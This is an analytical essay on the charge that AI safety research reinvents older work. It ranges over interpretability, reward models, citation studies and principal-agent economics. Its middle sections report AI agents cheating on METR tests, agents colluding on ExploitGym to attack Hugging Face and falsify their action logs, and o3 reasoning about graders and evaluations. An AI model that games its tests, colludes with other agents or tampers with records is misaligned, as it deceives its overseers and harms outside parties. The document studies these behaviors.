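# Defenses against the charge that AI safety research reinvents older work

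## What critics mean by reinvention, and the four replies

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, including harm their builders did not intend. The field is young, and much of it developed outside university departments. Critics who accuse it of reinvention say that its researchers keep rediscovering results already known in economics, engineering, computer security and mainstream machine learning, and that they give these results new names without citing the originals. Defenders have four main replies, which answer different parts of the complaint.

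*The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), a series of LessWrong forum posts by the interpretability researcher Stephen Casper, states the charge more exactly than most. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained AI system, and Casper wrote that safety researchers in this field had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" several existing lines of work. His first example was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithm that a network has learned. A researcher has to guess an algorithm and then test whether it fits. Casper argued that the guessing step is very close to program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from examples or specifications, and that specialists in program synthesis already had textbooks on why it breaks down on large problems. Other machine learning researchers had meanwhile built tools for turning networks into decision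 trees or short programs, and he thought some of these researchers were ahead of the safety researchers at mechanistic interpretability.

His other examples are rather different in kind. He wrote that detecting a model that only pretends to share its makers' aims is almost the same technical problem as detecting a trojan, a hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a network, usually by tampering with its training data. But he added that many safety researchers understood this well and did excellent work on trojans. He had a smaller complaint about a 2022 method that uses a model's internal activity to detect when it makes false statements. He objected that the method had an unfamiliar name and was presented without engaging with the existing literature on "probes", the usual word for classifiers of this type. He also said that "superposition", a popular term in the field, is a new name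 for an older idea, though some of his readers disagreed. He saw a habit behind all of this, having often heard people in the field advise junior researchers to read little and start a project.

The 2024 post *Alignment Gaps* extends the charge beyond interpretability. It pairs four research topics with literatures that its author says safety researchers overlook. It pairs mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, which translates a network into logical formulas and proves things about it. Work on debate, where two AI systems argue before a human judge, is paired with about two decades of research on formal dialogue games that the original debate paper did not mention. Value alignment, the effort to make an AI system's preferences match human ones, is paired with computational social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The author is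 less critical of the fourth topic, cooperative AI, praising a preprint on its open problems for covering earlier work well and suggesting only that it add research on algorithmic fairness.

The author thinks these gaps do harm because researchers may reinvent existing science, miss the chance to build on it and fail to credit it. A weakness in this argument is that the author, who declares a bias toward formal methods, argues only that the overlooked research is relevant and declines to show in detail how it would help with any alignment problem. The post also claims that verification tools can check networks with hundreds of millions of parameters in seconds, which would matter a great deal, but this claim rests on a personal communication.

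### The basic terms

Most of the disputed work concerns deep learning, which trains neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights, and training changes these weights a little at a time until the network does better on its task. In reinforcement learning, or training by reward, the network tries something and receives a score, and training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

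People cannot score millions of chatbot answers by hand, so developers collect a smaller number of human judgments and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict them. A reward model is one example of an overseer, which is any person, institution or automated judge that scores, monitors or corrects an AI system. Its score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want, as an exam mark is for knowledge.

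Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people or systems are rewarded for raising it. For example, a score that tracks good writing on ordinary text may stop tracking it once a model is trained to maximize that score.

A system optimizes against its overseer when it finds behavior that scores well with the overseer but fails to do what the overseer wanted. The system need not be malicious, or even aware that it is doing this. This happened early in machine translation and summarization, where researchers trained text generators on scores that counted how many words an output shared with a human-written reference. The generators produced clumsy text with excellent scores.

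### Four claims inside one charge

Casper's examples already suggest that "reinvention" covers more than one kind of fault. Researchers who know about trojans and work on them have failed to credit nobody, even if the problem is an old one. The charge contains four claims:

1. The idea is the same as one that an older field already had.
2. The authors did not know the earlier work, or knew it and did not credit it.
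3. Researchers spent effort on something that others had already done.
4. Researchers missed results that would have helped them.

Each claim needs its own evidence. To show that two ideas are the same, a critic has to compare them. The critic can check whether a paper gave credit by reading its reference list, but can't tell from the list whether the authors had read the earlier work. Duplicated effort is harder to show, because the critic must argue that the later work was unnecessary, and replications are often necessary. To show that researchers missed something useful, the critic has to name the result and say what it would have changed.

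A paper can be open to one of the four claims but not the others, as an invented example shows. A team trains a chatbot against an automated judge and notices that the chatbot has learned the judge's tastes. The team then switches among five judges, measures how often it has to switch before flattery stops raising the chatbot's score, and publishes the number. Suppose that accountants had long told companies to change auditors every few years for much the same reason, and that the team never looked. Its paper fails to give credit, but the other three claims don't apply. The paper contributes a measured rate for neural networks, which no accountant had, nobody had already run the experiment, and nothing in the auditing journals would have changed the design. But suppose an auditing study had also found that rotation does little good when all the auditors trained at the same firm, and the team's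 five judges are copies of one model. Then the paper has missed a useful result as well, which is a more serious fault than the missing citation.

In the comments on Casper's series, a reader suggested that causal scrubbing, a method from safety researchers for testing explanations of a network, might duplicate published work on causal abstraction. One of the method's developers replied that they had known that work well, considered it importantly different, and had forgotten to cite it. The developer thus admitted failing to give credit but denied that the work was the same, and these two positions are consistent.

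*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) comes closer than either post to measuring the alleged reinvention. It compares reward models, which alignment researchers helped to develop, with evaluation metrics, the automatic scores that language researchers have long used to grade machine-written text. Both take a piece of text and return a grade. Gehrmann still distinguishes the two, since metrics tend to judge one narrow quality while a reward model has to judge many tasks at once, and he advises against merging the two fields.

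To see whether each field credited the other, he sampled up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025 and searched the titles and abstracts of the works they cited for signal words such as "metric" and "reward". Fewer than 10% of all citations went from one field to the other, while almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers went to other work on reward. Keyword counts are crude, but the choice of keywords is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

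Gehrmann tested the charge of missed results on a benchmark for reward models. The team that built it had found that the models struggled to pick the better of two translations when the two were close in quality, and had concluded that the task needed "more sophisticated mechanisms", but had not tried any translation metrics. Gehrmann tried CometKiwi, a metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. On translations from English into Chinese it scored 86, against 80 for GPT-4o, the best of the large models. Into German it scored 68, a point behind the best large model. On translations into English, however, it scored 59 from both languages, while GPT-4o scored 71 and 77. So the team had missed a useful method for two of the four translation directions. Gehrmann also reports "redundant terminology and repeated pitfalls" across the two fields, which is evidence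 of duplicated effort, but he doesn't estimate how much work was wasted.

### How separate the research communities are

If safety researchers seldom meet people from other fields, ignorance of those fields is a likely explanation for missing citations. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a Transformer article based largely on interviews, describes how safety researchers became separated from academia. Until recently, most academics regarded alignment research as "very fringe", according to David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal. Universities could not afford the computing power to train leading models, and academic publishing was slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Safety researchers therefore built their own training programs, found their own donors, and began publishing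 on LessWrong and similar sites.

Krueger once listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding the usual machine learning venues. One was that they already worked with everybody they wanted to talk to. This affects credit, because researchers who write for their immediate colleagues have little reason to survey other people's work. The publication Transformer also reports that researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text, are annoyed at newcomers to mechanistic interpretability who "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. The report relies on testimony and doesn't count cases. Transformer is not a rival of the field, though, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds a good deal of AI safety work.

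The counts that exist mostly compare AI safety with AI ethics, the study of harms such as bias and unfair treatment in systems already in use. Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers in the two fields from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Their main finding is that 83.1% of co-authorship ties joined two people in the same field. Chains of shared co-authors connected 16.9% of cross-field pairs within five steps, compared with 21.5% when field labels were assigned at random on the same network.

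The divide is real, but some of the study's figures exaggerate it. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51% had a mixed record by the study's own keyword scoring. The published percentages fit a calculation with only three kinds of tie (safety with safety, ethics with ethics, and safety with ethics), so the study seems to have either dropped the mixed authors or put each of them on one side. Roytburg and Miller stress that the best-connected 1% of authors sit on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of that concentration comes from the general shape of the network, not from the split between safety and ethics.

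Co-authorship measures who works together, but people can read one another's work for years without writing a paper together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) provide better evidence about reading in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, which examined 3,555 papers. They found that 60% of safety papers never refer to ethics research and 75% of ethics papers never refer to safety research. Their headline figure, that 95.4% of papers are "disengaged" from the other field, needs more care because it includes papers that cite the other field in passing and depends on a language model's grading. When the two researchers graded a sample themselves, they at first agreed only moderately with the model. They warn that concepts may be "rediscovered" without citation when camps share venues while talking past each other, but they count no instances.

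Safety research can be distant from ethics without being distant from machine learning. Of the 2,182 safety papers in *Whose Safety?* (2026), 97.1% appeared at machine learning and natural language processing venues. This count leaves out the forum posts and preprints that Casper and *Alignment Gaps* are concerned with, but it shows that safety researchers do publish where other machine learning researchers would see their work. None of these comparisons covers economics, safety engineering or computer security. The counts support the claim that many safety researchers do not know, or do not cite, work in neighboring fields, but a network map cannot show whether the ideas are the same.

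### The four replies

The novelty reply is that AI safety research is not repeating an older idea. According to this reply, older fields never studied general agents that optimize against their overseers, and what they knew about dishonest employees or faulty machines concerns a different subject. If this is right, the claim of duplicated effort is largely wrong too, because there was no earlier work to duplicate. The claim about missed results could still be true, because a neighboring subject may hold useful ones.

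Defenders who give the restatement reply concede that the problem is old but argue that restating it in deep learning terms is itself a contribution. A successful restatement would answer the claim of duplicated effort. It could also answer the claim about missed results, but only if it includes the old results.

The translation-cost reply holds that finding and using work written in another field's vocabulary takes more effort than critics allow. This would excuse authors for not knowing the earlier work. If searching really does take more effort than starting afresh, it would also make some duplicated work and some missed results acceptable. The reply doesn't address whether the ideas are the same. *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, a post by an alignment researcher, gives evidence that translation is hard, at least in the other direction. It describes his work explaining alignment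 concepts to machine learning researchers as "laborious and unrewarding", and says he now thinks he should have done less of it. The post also concedes that machine learning researchers are good at making alignment researchers attend to the existing literature.

Defenders who make the citation reply say that early AI safety papers did cite older fields and use their work. If they are right, the claim about credit is false for those papers, and the claim about missed results is also false where the papers used the older results. Later papers by other people have to be judged separately.

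None of these replies excuses a missing citation on its own. Even if a subject is new, an author can cite related work. An author who restates a problem can cite the earlier statement. The difficulty of translation explains why an author missed a paper, but only until somebody points it out. The citation reply claims only that certain papers have nothing to excuse. When a reader likened the demands of *Alignment Gaps* to asking human psychologists to cite research on mice, its author answered that nobody has to cite everything relevant and that a quick search on similar keywords is enough. If the search turns up something close, the researcher can mention the work, argue that it does not apply, or use it and show where it fails.

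## Is an agent that works against its overseer a new subject?

Defenders of AI safety research seldom set out the whole novelty reply in one place. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some AI systems are general agents.
2. These systems can optimize against the people and programs that oversee them.
3. No older field studied systems of this kind.
4. So results from older fields do not settle the safety problems that these systems raise.

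The philosopher Nick Bostrom came close to stating premise 3 in a 2014 book on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. According to a chapter summary published by the IEET, an institute for the ethics of new technology, Bostrom separated two problems of delegation. The backers of an AI project need the engineers they hire to serve the backers' interests, which is a standard problem in economics. The engineers need the AI to pursue the goals they intended, which the summary calls "a unique problem" once the AI passes a certain level of intelligence.

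The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes a similar claim about existing systems. Reward hacking means getting a high reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The survey treats it as an old curiosity of reinforcement learning that brings "qualitatively new and systemic risks" in large models. But older results can still apply to something new, and Bostrom himself takes his description of the problem from economics.

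### What the premises mean

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that applies skills such as reasoning, memory and planning at or above human level across a wide range of real tasks. If premise 1 required that much generality, the novelty reply would be an argument about future machines. Here it is enough to call a system general if it can use the same skills on many unrelated tasks, including some that nobody trained it for. Ngo and colleagues give the example of InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English and which also followed them in French.

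*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, if its actions influenced the world in a different way. This definition can be applied as a test. If a chess player were told that whoever gets checkmated now wins, she would start exposing her king, so she is an agent. The chess clock would keep ticking as before, so it is not. The definition doesn't require feelings, consciousness or a lasting ambition.

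Optimizing against an overseer comes in three degrees, which need different amounts of knowledge:

- *Exploiting*: the system arrives at behavior that a flawed score rewards, with no picture of the scorer.
- *Modeling*: the system uses information or guesses about how the scorer works when it decides what to do.
- *Hiding*: the system keeps the scorer from noticing something that the scorer would mark down, either by misbehaving only when nobody is checking or by changing the evidence.

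A system that only exploits flaws in its feedback can still fool people. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched a claw through a camera and rewarded it for grabbing a ball. The claw learned to sit between the camera and the ball, so that it seemed to be holding the ball. The network could learn this without representing its judges, because training strengthened whatever behavior they approved of.

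Safety researchers usually sort these behaviors differently. *AI Alignment* (2023), another survey, classifies reward hacking as a kind of "specification gaming", and reward tampering, in which a system corrupts the process that produces its reward, as a special case of reward hacking. Those terms describe what happens to the score but don't specify how much the system knows about its scorer. Ngo and colleagues' term "situationally-aware reward hacking" comes closer to the three degrees because it describes a system that both models its scorer and hides from it. Such a system behaves as intended most of the time and exploits flaws only where it predicts that nobody will notice.

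### Five test cases

The definitions have to work on ordinary cases before they can settle anything about AI. The table gives the results for five.

| Case | General? | Exploits? | Models the scorer? | Hides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thermostat | No | No | No | No |
| Insects evolving resistance to a pesticide | No | Yes | No | No |
| A student who studies only for the exam | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
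| An embezzling employee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A language model that special-cases its tests | Usually | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |

The thermostat fails Kenton and colleagues' test for an agent because, if an electrician wired it to the air conditioner by mistake, it would keep switching the air conditioner on as the room got colder. A thermostat mounted above a radiator may also turn the heating off while the bedrooms are still freezing, because its reading is a poor proxy for a warm house. This is bad for the owner, but the thermostat didn't search for behavior that would exploit the poor reading, and optimizing against an overseer requires such a search.

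In the pesticide case, the search happens across generations. The spray kills most of the insects, and the survivors pass on whatever protected them. The population adapts even though no single insect does, and a different poison would have changed it differently. Training can similarly lead a neural network to exploit a flaw in its score without the network looking for one, so the exploit alone is weak evidence that the network is an agent.

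Evolution can produce hiding as well. Ngo and colleagues cite a 2001 study of digital organisms that evolved to recognize an evaluation, stop their unwanted behavior while it lasted, and resume it afterwards. The organisms did not have general intelligence, and selection can produce such a habit without giving a system any model of the people testing it. The study appeared long before the first large language model.

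The student is a general agent who models her examiner. She reads ten years of past exams, sees that no question covers the last chapter, and skips it. She hides nothing, since she would study the same way with the examiner sitting beside her.

The embezzler pays invoices from a company that he secretly owns. He keeps each invoice just under the amount that needs a second signature, and he files convincing paperwork. He reaches all three degrees, and like other people he is a general agent. Economists have long studied employees who work against their employers, so premise 3 is false if "systems of this kind" means only "general agents that optimize against their overseers". A defender has to name a difference between AI systems and dishonest employees and show that it matters.

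The language model is the hardest case to classify. Suppose a user asks it for a program that converts dates from one calendar to another, and it writes one that returns the right answer for the twelve dates a test checks and nonsense for every other date. If training only strengthened a shortcut, the model is exploiting the test. If it worked out which dates the test would check, it was modeling the test. If it also told the user that the program handles any date, it was hiding the shortcut. The code could be identical in all three cases, and a small network that isn't general, trained only to write date converters, might produce it too.

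To tell these apart, researchers need evidence beyond the output. They mostly use the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task did not allow. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

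The measured time horizon depended on how METR scored the cheating. METR's standard method, which counts cheated tasks as failures, gave about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding those tasks gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* explains that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or longer, so estimates in that range are based on very few tasks.

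Even the lowest estimate supports premise 1, because a model that can finish half of the software tasks that would take a skilled person a full working day is carrying out long sequences of actions and adjusting to the results. The suite is weaker evidence of generality, since all the tasks involve software. The spread between the estimates matters for premise 2, because the model's cheating made its measurement uncertain by a factor of more than twenty.

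METR also observed that the model concealed misbehavior. Incidents that OpenAI disclosed to METR included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence. The rates call for caution because METR warns that a task's wording can affect how often a model cheats, and because OpenAI had the right to approve the post, although METR states that it changed no conclusions in response. Still, the model did not cheat because it misunderstood instructions. METR had already concluded in its *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), a summary of earlier work on chains of thought, that models which cheat are "aware that this cheating behavior is not in line with user intentions".

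The most detailed evidence comes from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, investigated at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs much of what the agents were trying to do from their messages and written reasoning.

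The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their scorer worked. They already had the answers, since within hours of setting up their message board they had worked out how to produce the proof for any task. Their reasoning shows that they were worried about a second check. After reading the paper on ExploitGym, they expected the scorer to examine how each agent had obtained its proof, and to disqualify those that had taken a shortcut. They modeled the scorer in great detail but were wrong about this check. OpenAI had not implemented it, so the shortcut would have succeeded.

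Some of the agents also tried to hide their actions from their overseer. At least 20% of those in the investigators' sample showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records contained falsified entries. The investigators found only small trials of falsification, but could not rule out having missed better ones. Agents that explained why they wanted to tamper with their records always cited the automated scorer, not the people at OpenAI. Yet OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). An overseer can apparently miss a large operation that few of the participants are trying to hide from it.

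The investigation had serious limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site, could not query the model most involved, and relied on AI systems to read most of the material. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report.

Other evidence comes from how often models write about being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, published figures on this in September 2025 for an OpenAI model called o3. Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI examined these figures further in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). They compared versions of o3 from different points in reinforcement learning meant to make it more capable, before any safety training. On tests of good conduct, the share of answers in which the model remarked that this looked like an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%.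 The training had included no tests of that sort. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya also counted "metagaming", a broader category that covers any reasoning about graders, rewards or monitoring that the task itself does not mention. Metagaming rose on both kinds of test. It also rose on a test where the length of the model's reasoning hardly changed, so the model was not simply writing more. In another test, the model learned that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment, and it remarked on evaluation more often as training progressed. There was no such increase when the researchers reversed the rule so that scoring below the threshold would block deployment. The model therefore wrote about tests more when it had a reason to do badly, rather than merely picking up a habit of mentioning them.

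Recognizing a test is a modest skill in itself. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) summarizes earlier work in which models picked up on clues such as testing vocabulary, a tool for submitting answers, or an unusually formal tone. A spam filter relies on similar clues, and nobody treats that as evidence of plotting. Evaluation awareness is evidence of modeling only when the model uses it to decide what to do, and evidence of hiding only when the model behaves worse if it expects nobody to look. In ordinary use, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies, though they warn against comparing the two figures.

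### Whether the behavior shows a stable goal

A skeptic can accept all of these results and still deny that the models have any lasting aim. A faulty test is a good rival explanation for the agents' behavior in the Hugging Face incident. In the LessWrong discussion of the investigation, a commenter pointed out that around 30–40% of ExploitGym's target programs were impossible to break in the intended way. The test had also told the agents to hack and warned them that other methods would not count. A capable system that is told to break into things and cannot succeed honestly will probably look for another way in. On this explanation, the remedy is to repair the test. At least one agent also reasoned that the activity was malicious and stayed out, although more than 90% of those already active on the message board joined the attack.

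The o3 results also leave room for doubt. In one of the tests that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied closely, the model reasoned more about oversight as training went on, but its rate of misaligned actions was about the same at the end as at the start. They found no case where it adopted a villainous persona, and they concede that they could not read its reasons for misbehaving directly from its chain of thought.

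Impossible tasks can't explain all the cheating, however. GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated on METR's software tasks, and most of those can presumably be done, because METR ranks them by how long skilled people need for them.

The objection also doesn't refute premise 2, because optimizing against an overseer doesn't require a stable goal, and the insects had none. Ngo and colleagues say a system has internal goals if it consistently selects behavior by predicting whether it will lead to favored outcomes. They take no firm position on how well existing networks fit this description, and claim only that future ones will fit it better.

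The objection does affect the remedy. If the impossible tasks in ExploitGym caused the cheating, most of it should stop once OpenAI repairs them all. If the agents have a general tendency to secure a good score by any available route, the cheating will reappear in the next test that has a flaw. Nobody has published the experiment that would decide between these explanations for the Hugging Face agents, and the investigators' remit did not cover how the behavior arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to find out what "motives" lie behind such incidents and where they came from.

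Hiding makes this question harder to answer, as it does for an auditor looking at a spotless set of accounts. On a test that tempts a model to falsify a log, o3's misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% after further training, and its metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned to stop writing its calculations down. METR draws a similar conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol. It finds the model's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also catch worse behavior, and it would worry more about a later model that seemed much better behaved.

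### New systems and old results

Even if a defender repairs premise 3, the conclusion doesn't follow, because old results often apply to new objects. Some results about overseers need no assumptions about psychology. If a grader receives the same evidence in two cases, it has no basis for scoring them differently. So a grader that sees only twelve correct dates cannot tell an honest date converter from a rigged one, however sophisticated the grader is. This holds whether the agent being graded is a student, an embezzler, a language model or some later system.

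Bostrom's book applies old reasoning to a new kind of agent, using a calculation that an economist could check without knowing anything about AI. As the IEET summary describes it, he imagined an AI that values only certain secret codes, which its makers hand over one at a time for good behavior. The first code gives the AI 99% of all the satisfaction it could ever get, the second gives 99% of what remains, and so on. If the AI misbehaves, it runs at least a 2% risk of losing the next code. If it cooperates, the risk is below 1%. The AI therefore does better to cooperate than to misbehave to secure the later codes, because those codes together are worth at most 1% of the total and it will probably receive them anyway if it cooperates.

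Bostrom doubted that the scheme would keep people safe. One of his reasons was that humans might be unable to tell whether the AI's work was any good, a problem homeowners also have when they hire a roofer. Another was that the AI might distrust the people who hand out the codes and take precautions against them that endanger humanity. A worker may also distrust the payroll office, but can do much less about it. The incentive calculation still applies to the AI, but it relies on an unstated assumption that fails here, that the agent is too weak to take over the system that rewards it.

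The Hugging Face agents broke a different assumption, that each agent pursues only its own score. A company that offers each salesperson a bonus usually relies on a similar assumption. Yet Wijk and colleagues found agents that risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the benefit of the others, which a theory based on this assumption would have predicted badly. The exception is smaller than it looks, though, because people with little to lose also take risks for their friends. Some agents recruited others that had little budget left, or told them that they had already disqualified themselves and had nothing to lose.

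To reach its conclusion, the novelty reply therefore needs the further premise that the older results depend on assumptions AI systems violate. Someone has to show this for each result. The conclusion could still be true if premise 3 is false. Accountants have long studied embezzlement, and companies still lose money to it. A defender could therefore give up the claim of novelty and argue that the older fields never solved the problem either, though this would not justify ignoring what those fields found.

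The remaining case for a new subject rests on a combination of features. General-purpose AI systems exploit and model their scorers, and sometimes hide from them, as a dishonest employee might. But an employee's character is mostly formed before the first day at work, whereas a developer's scoring shapes the model itself, much as a pesticide shapes the insect population it is sprayed on. A developer can also run thousands of copies of a model at once and read at least part of the reasoning behind their actions, and an employer can do neither with staff. Older results that depend on one of these differences may fail for AI systems, and a defender who sets such a result aside should be able to say which difference is responsible. Other older results still apply. Finding out whether an older field had already studied enough of this combination requires checking what it published, and the obvious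 places to look are economics and computer security, which has always dealt with intelligent attackers.

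## Economics already studied agents who game their employers

In economics, a principal is someone who delegates a task, and an agent is someone who carries it out. Principal-agent theory studies what happens when the agent has her own aims and knows things the principal does not. She learns how the principal will measure her work, then does whatever serves her best under that measure. The theory is therefore the strongest counterexample to premise 3 of the novelty reply, the claim that no older field studied general agents that optimize against their overseers.

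### From anecdotes to a theory

Steven Kerr's *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, a 1975 management article updated in 1995, describes an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. The company measured accuracy by counting returned checks and complaint letters. Customers who were overpaid often kept quiet, so new employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" The company also withheld the annual raise from anyone who was absent three times in six months, but it counted a ten-day absence as a single absence. An employee close to the limit could therefore stay home ill until an earlier absence was too old to count.

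Some of Kerr's evidence is weaker. In Broward County, Florida, court-appointed psychiatrists earned $325 for finding an elderly or disabled person incapacitated and $125 for finding the person competent. Of the 598 cases completed in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity. The higher fee may explain this, but people may also bring such cases only when the person is plainly incapable. Kerr gives no figure for a county that paid the same fee for either finding.

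Kerr blamed these failures partly on managers' liking for simple numbers and partly on some parts of a job being easier to see than others. He did not work out how strongly a manager should reward a flawed measure, a question Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) treated mathematically in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. One of their main examples is a proposal to tie teachers' pay to students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop teaching whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Some teachers go further and cheat. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave her geography classes answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

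Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the best contract can be a fixed wage with no bonus, even when the employer can measure part of the job well, because a bonus for that part draws the employee's attention away from the rest. Their formal model, published in 1991, also allows for employees who tamper with the accounts.

Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a related model that the economist George Baker published in 1992. In it, the employer pays for an imperfect proxy and the employee puts effort in the wrong places, so the best incentives are weaker than the standard theory had suggested. In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002), Baker described performance measures by their risk, which is the part of a score that depends on luck, and their distortion, which is the mismatch between what raises the score and what the employer values.

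### A worked example

A simple model of distortion needs only two kinds of effort. Suppose a company wants a call center employee to answer calls and explain things honestly to callers. Her effort *e* is a pair of numbers, the first for answering and the second for explaining. The company values both equally, so the worth of each is given by *f* = (1, 1). The value of her work is *f·e*, the sum of each kind of effort multiplied by its worth.

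The company can't see this value, only a score based on the number of calls she closes, which is *μ·e* with *μ* = (1, −0.5). A unit of answering adds a point, while a unit of honest explanation takes up time and so lowers the score by half a point. The amount of explanation can be negative, because she can mislead callers to get them off the line. Her effort costs her ½|*e*|², half the sum of the squares of the two numbers, so each extra bit of effort is more tiring than the last. The company pays her a fixed salary plus a bonus of *β* for each point of score.

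She adds effort of each kind until the last bit costs her as much as it earns. The last bit of answering costs her an amount equal to the answering she already does and earns her *β*, so she chooses *β* units of it. The same reasoning gives −0.5*β* for explaining, so *e* = *βμ*. The company's values *f* do not appear in this formula. By changing the bonus, the company can make her go further in the direction the score rewards, but it can't change the direction.

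The surplus is the value of her work minus the cost of her effort. Her pay drops out because it only moves money from the company to her, and the company can adjust the fixed salary so that she is just willing to take the job. Substituting *e* = *βμ* gives a surplus of *β*(*f·μ*) − ½*β*²|*μ*|². Here *f·μ* is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and |*μ*|² is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so the surplus is 0.5*β* − 0.625*β*². The value of her work grows in proportion to the bonus and the cost of her effort grows with its square, so beyond some point a larger bonus lowers the surplus. The surplus is highest at *β*\* = *f·μ*/|*μ*|² = 0.5/1.25 = 0.4.

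| Bonus rate | Answering | Explaining | Score | Value | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.625 | −0.125 |
| Effort directed freely | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The last row shows the surplus if the company could choose her effort directly. Even the best bonus achieves only a tenth of that. This fraction equals the squared cosine of the angle between *f* and *μ*, so it depends on how well the score matches the company's values, and no choice of bonus can improve it. She would score 0.5 points if the company chose her effort, the same as under the best bonus, when she misleads callers.

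Luck reduces the surplus further if it affects the score and the employee dislikes uncertain pay. The denominator in the formula for *β*\* then gains a term, her dislike of risk multiplied by the variance of the score. When that term is also 1.25, the best bonus falls to 0.2 and the surplus to 0.05.

In this linear model, the value of the employee's work keeps rising with the bonus, and the surplus falls only because effort is costly. The model is too simple to produce the curve researchers have measured for reward models, on which the quality of the output itself rises and then falls.

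Since a better bonus can't repair a bad score, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. They also found that an employer should restrict outside activities most tightly when an employee's main work is hard to measure. A salesperson on commission can be allowed more personal business in office hours than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage, because the commission gives the salesperson a reason to return to work. The same reasoning suggests that an AI agent should have fewer tools and permissions when its work is harder to grade. Researchers who design such limits would benefit from knowing this result.

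### What the model assumes

The calculation takes four things for granted:

1. The employee arrives with her own preferences, and the bonus doesn't change them.
2. The company knows what she could do, and how each action affects the score and the value.
3. Somebody enforces the contract.
4. She wants the pay.

The first assumption fails in training, because a developer's scoring changes the network itself. Part of the result still holds, because training strengthens whatever scores well and so also moves the network in the direction of *μ* rather than *f*, whether or not the network wants anything. But *β* now corresponds roughly to how far the developer lets training push the network from its starting point, rather than to a price, and the argument about fixed salaries has no counterpart.

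Economists do not always treat preferences as fixed either. In *Misaligned Agents* (2026), Chaigneau argues that firms do best to hire managers who care especially about things that are hard to measure. In *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026), Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet similarly argue that such a manager can be a better choice than one who shares the investors' preferences. A firm can then reward profits strongly and rely on the manager's own concern to protect what is hard to measure.

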